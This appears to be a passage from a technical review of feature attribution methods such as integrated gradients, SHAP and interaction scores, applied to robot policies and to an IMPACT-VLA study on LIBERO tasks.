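One might hope that a better attribution method could predict these conflicts from familiar inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't do so without further assumptions. Their question is how a model's output changes when one input moves within a chosen range around its current value and the others stay fixed. The result has four premises:

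1. **The method is complete.** Its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
2. **The method is linear.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.
3. **The baseline reaches outside the range in question.** The input must also be able to vary continuously within that range.
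4. **The model class is rich enough.** It must include models that behave in any way the researcher might want to detect within the range, and that consist of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Integrated gradients satisfies the first two premises, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Plain gradients and attention weights are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

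Now suppose a researcher wants to use the score to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, of correctly keeping it. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, of correctly rejecting the first. Then for any decision rule based on the score,

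$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gets 50% on both, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof constructs models with the same score and different behaviour. For example, suppose a goal coordinate is currently 0, the baseline is 1, and we want to know how the policy responds to goals between −0.2 and 0.2. One policy is $a = -g$ everywhere. Another is $a = g$ up to 0.2, after which its output falls in a straight line to −1 at $g = 1$. Both output 0 at the current goal and −1 at the baseline, so a complete method gives the goal a score of 1 in both. But if the goal moves slightly to the right, the first policy sends the robot left and the second sends it right. If the method is also linear, the goal's score is still 1 when the policies have other inputs that don't affect the output.

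Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the theorem to groups of inputs, so it can apply to the total score of a goal channel. The exception is when the observation is fixed and the baseline is another valid goal. The goal's total then shows whether switching to that other goal would change the agent's output, but it gives no guarantee about a third goal.

Because a worst-case theorem doesn't show that the scores fail on networks people train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could tell if increasing an input raises the output, and if the output is unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, so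 they are weaker evidence about a whole goal channel.

### Replies to the theorems

**Restricting the class of models can make attribution informative.** If every model were linear, all the methods above would recover its behaviour exactly. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how much restriction is needed. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the model's output at the explained point does not already rule out. Gradients are uninformative in this sense for differentiable functions in general, even when the size of the gradient has a known limit. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

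For example, suppose the derivative of the action with respect to the goal is 0.5 and can change by at most 1 per metre. Moving the goal by 0.2 metres must change the action by $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, give or take $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$. For a move of one metre, the change could be anything from 0 to 1. But researchers don't usually know such a limit for a robot policy.

Günther and colleagues also analyse two inputs that always agree in the data, as goal and scene may. In this case, for functions that are constant within each cell of a grid and average zero over the data, SHAP values contain no information about predictions on the data beyond the prediction being explained. SHAP also evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, where its outputs can be anything without affecting its predictions on familiar inputs. Those combinations are the relevant ones for a researcher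 interested in conflicts, but reporting each result is clearer than averaging them into a score. Günther and colleagues prove that their main negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, though their framework covers only tabular data and conclusions that are certain rather than probable.

One option is to ask only about small changes to the goal. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to an input if the range is small enough. Complete and linear methods can fail even at this, because a distant baseline affects their scores. Asking only about small changes helps when a target position moves by a centimetre, but not when the request changes from the stove to the plate.

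**Test the specific question directly.** To find out whether an output changes, one can run the model on altered inputs. If its output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test with perfect specificity and

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

after $n$ runs, where $\delta$ is the size of the range and $\varepsilon$ the smallest change in output that matters. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten inputs that can all vary together, they estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. Goals are often much easier to test because there are few of them. In LIBERO's Goal suite, ten runs of the network are enough to compare the policy's next action under all ten instructions.

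Earlier work cited by Günther and colleagues shows that engineers can train a model so that its attributions understate how much it uses an input. This is another reason to test that dependence directly.

### Credit for combinations of inputs

Another response is to drop completeness, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue is too restrictive in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They build scores from simple step functions instead. In one version, an input's score is the average output when that input stays fixed and the other takes every value from 0 to 1. At $g = s = 1$, the either-or policy gives goal and scene a score of 1 each, while the policy that needs both gives them ½ each. These scores distinguish the two policies, which Shapley values could not do. But a policy that always turns left also gives each input a score of 1, so dropping completeness doesn't by itself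 make scores reliable.

Single scores can also hide an input's importance completely. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an input can be relevant to a prediction and have a Shapley value of zero. A robot example shows how cancellation can do this. Let $g = 1$ mean "fetch the cup" and $g = 0$ "stay still", and let $s = 1$ if the cup is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The policy $a = g(2s - 1)$ moves left at $+1$ and right at $-1$. When the robot has to fetch a cup on its left, and the baseline is to stay still with the cup on the right, the goal's Shapley value is

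$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 - 0) = 0$$

The goal gets no credit, although without it the robot would not move.

Adding a score for the pair solves both problems. The interaction between two inputs is the amount by which their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction term is $-1$ for the either-or policy, 0 for the goal-following policy and $+1$ for the policy that needs both inputs. A negative value is a sign that the goal and the scene are redundant. For the either-or policy, the goal and the scene each contribute 1 alone, and the pair contributes $-1$. Together with $f(0,0)$, these three numbers reproduce the policy's output in all four cases.

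*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measures the error of a set of scores by restoring every possible subset of inputs and comparing the change in output with the sum of the relevant scores. For the either-or policy, separate scores for the goal and the scene always leave a total error of at least 1, but adding a score for the pair reduces it to zero. The paper proves similar lower bounds for larger functions whose terms share inputs, and its calculations suggest that the smallest possible error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Scores for groups can reach zero error, but only if the groups match the way the function combines its inputs.

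### Re-running the robot with parts of its input replaced

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, apply Shapley values and interactions to whole robot episodes. Like Beechey and colleagues, who proposed crediting inputs with their contribution to an agent's performance, they explain success instead of a single action. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on 30 tasks, ten each from LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Goal suites:

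1. Record one successful run of each task and divide it into three to six phases where the arm's movement changes.
2. Treat each of four inputs in each phase as a separate block. The inputs are the main camera, the wrist camera, the robot's joint state and the instruction.
3. Choose some blocks to replace, using an average image, an average joint state or an empty instruction.
4. Run the policy again from the same starting point. The robot sees the consequences of its altered actions, and the experimenters record whether it completes the task.
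5. Start with every block replaced and restore them one at a time in random order. A block's score is the average change in success when it returns, over 128 orders.

With $N$ blocks, this takes $128(N+1)$ runs. A task with five phases has 20 blocks and needs 2,688 runs, whereas trying every combination once would take about a million. For all 30 tasks, the formula gives about 78,000 runs. Kim and Park repeated the procedure with four kinds of replacement. In artificial problems with known answers, 128 orders gave rankings that correlated above 0.89 with the true ones.

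The most important input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the Goal suite, the instruction contributed most in the early phases. To check the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured how much success fell (deletion). They then kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned (insertion). Higher values are better in both columns.

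| How the blocks were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from full episodes | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replacing one block at a time in full episodes | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| At random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Shapley values from full episodes clearly beat the single-step score on both the deletion and insertion tests. A single-step score measures how much a missing input disturbs the arm, but not whether the robot later recovers. Most of the gain on deletion seems to come from running the full episode, since replacing one block at a time did about as well. It did much worse on insertion, perhaps partly because of redundancy. If either of two blocks is enough, replacing one at a time gives both a score of zero. All the insertion scores are low, however, because a robot rarely succeeds with so few of its inputs intact.

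Kim and Park also measured interactions between blocks in different phases, and about 31% were negative. In these pairs, the later block added 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier one was present and 0.082 when it was missing. This difference is weak evidence of redundancy, because a negative interaction by definition means that the later block adds more when the earlier one is missing. New runs of selected pairs give better evidence. The average interaction was still negative for 38 pairs that had looked redundant (−0.066), but it was much smaller in magnitude than the positive average for 52 complementary pairs (+0.182).

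The experiment covered one policy and one reference run per task. It tested only an empty string in place of the instruction and counted only success at the original task. It can therefore show when the robot needs its instruction to succeed, but not what the robot would do with a conflicting one. The same design could test this by substituting another valid instruction and recording which task the robot completes.
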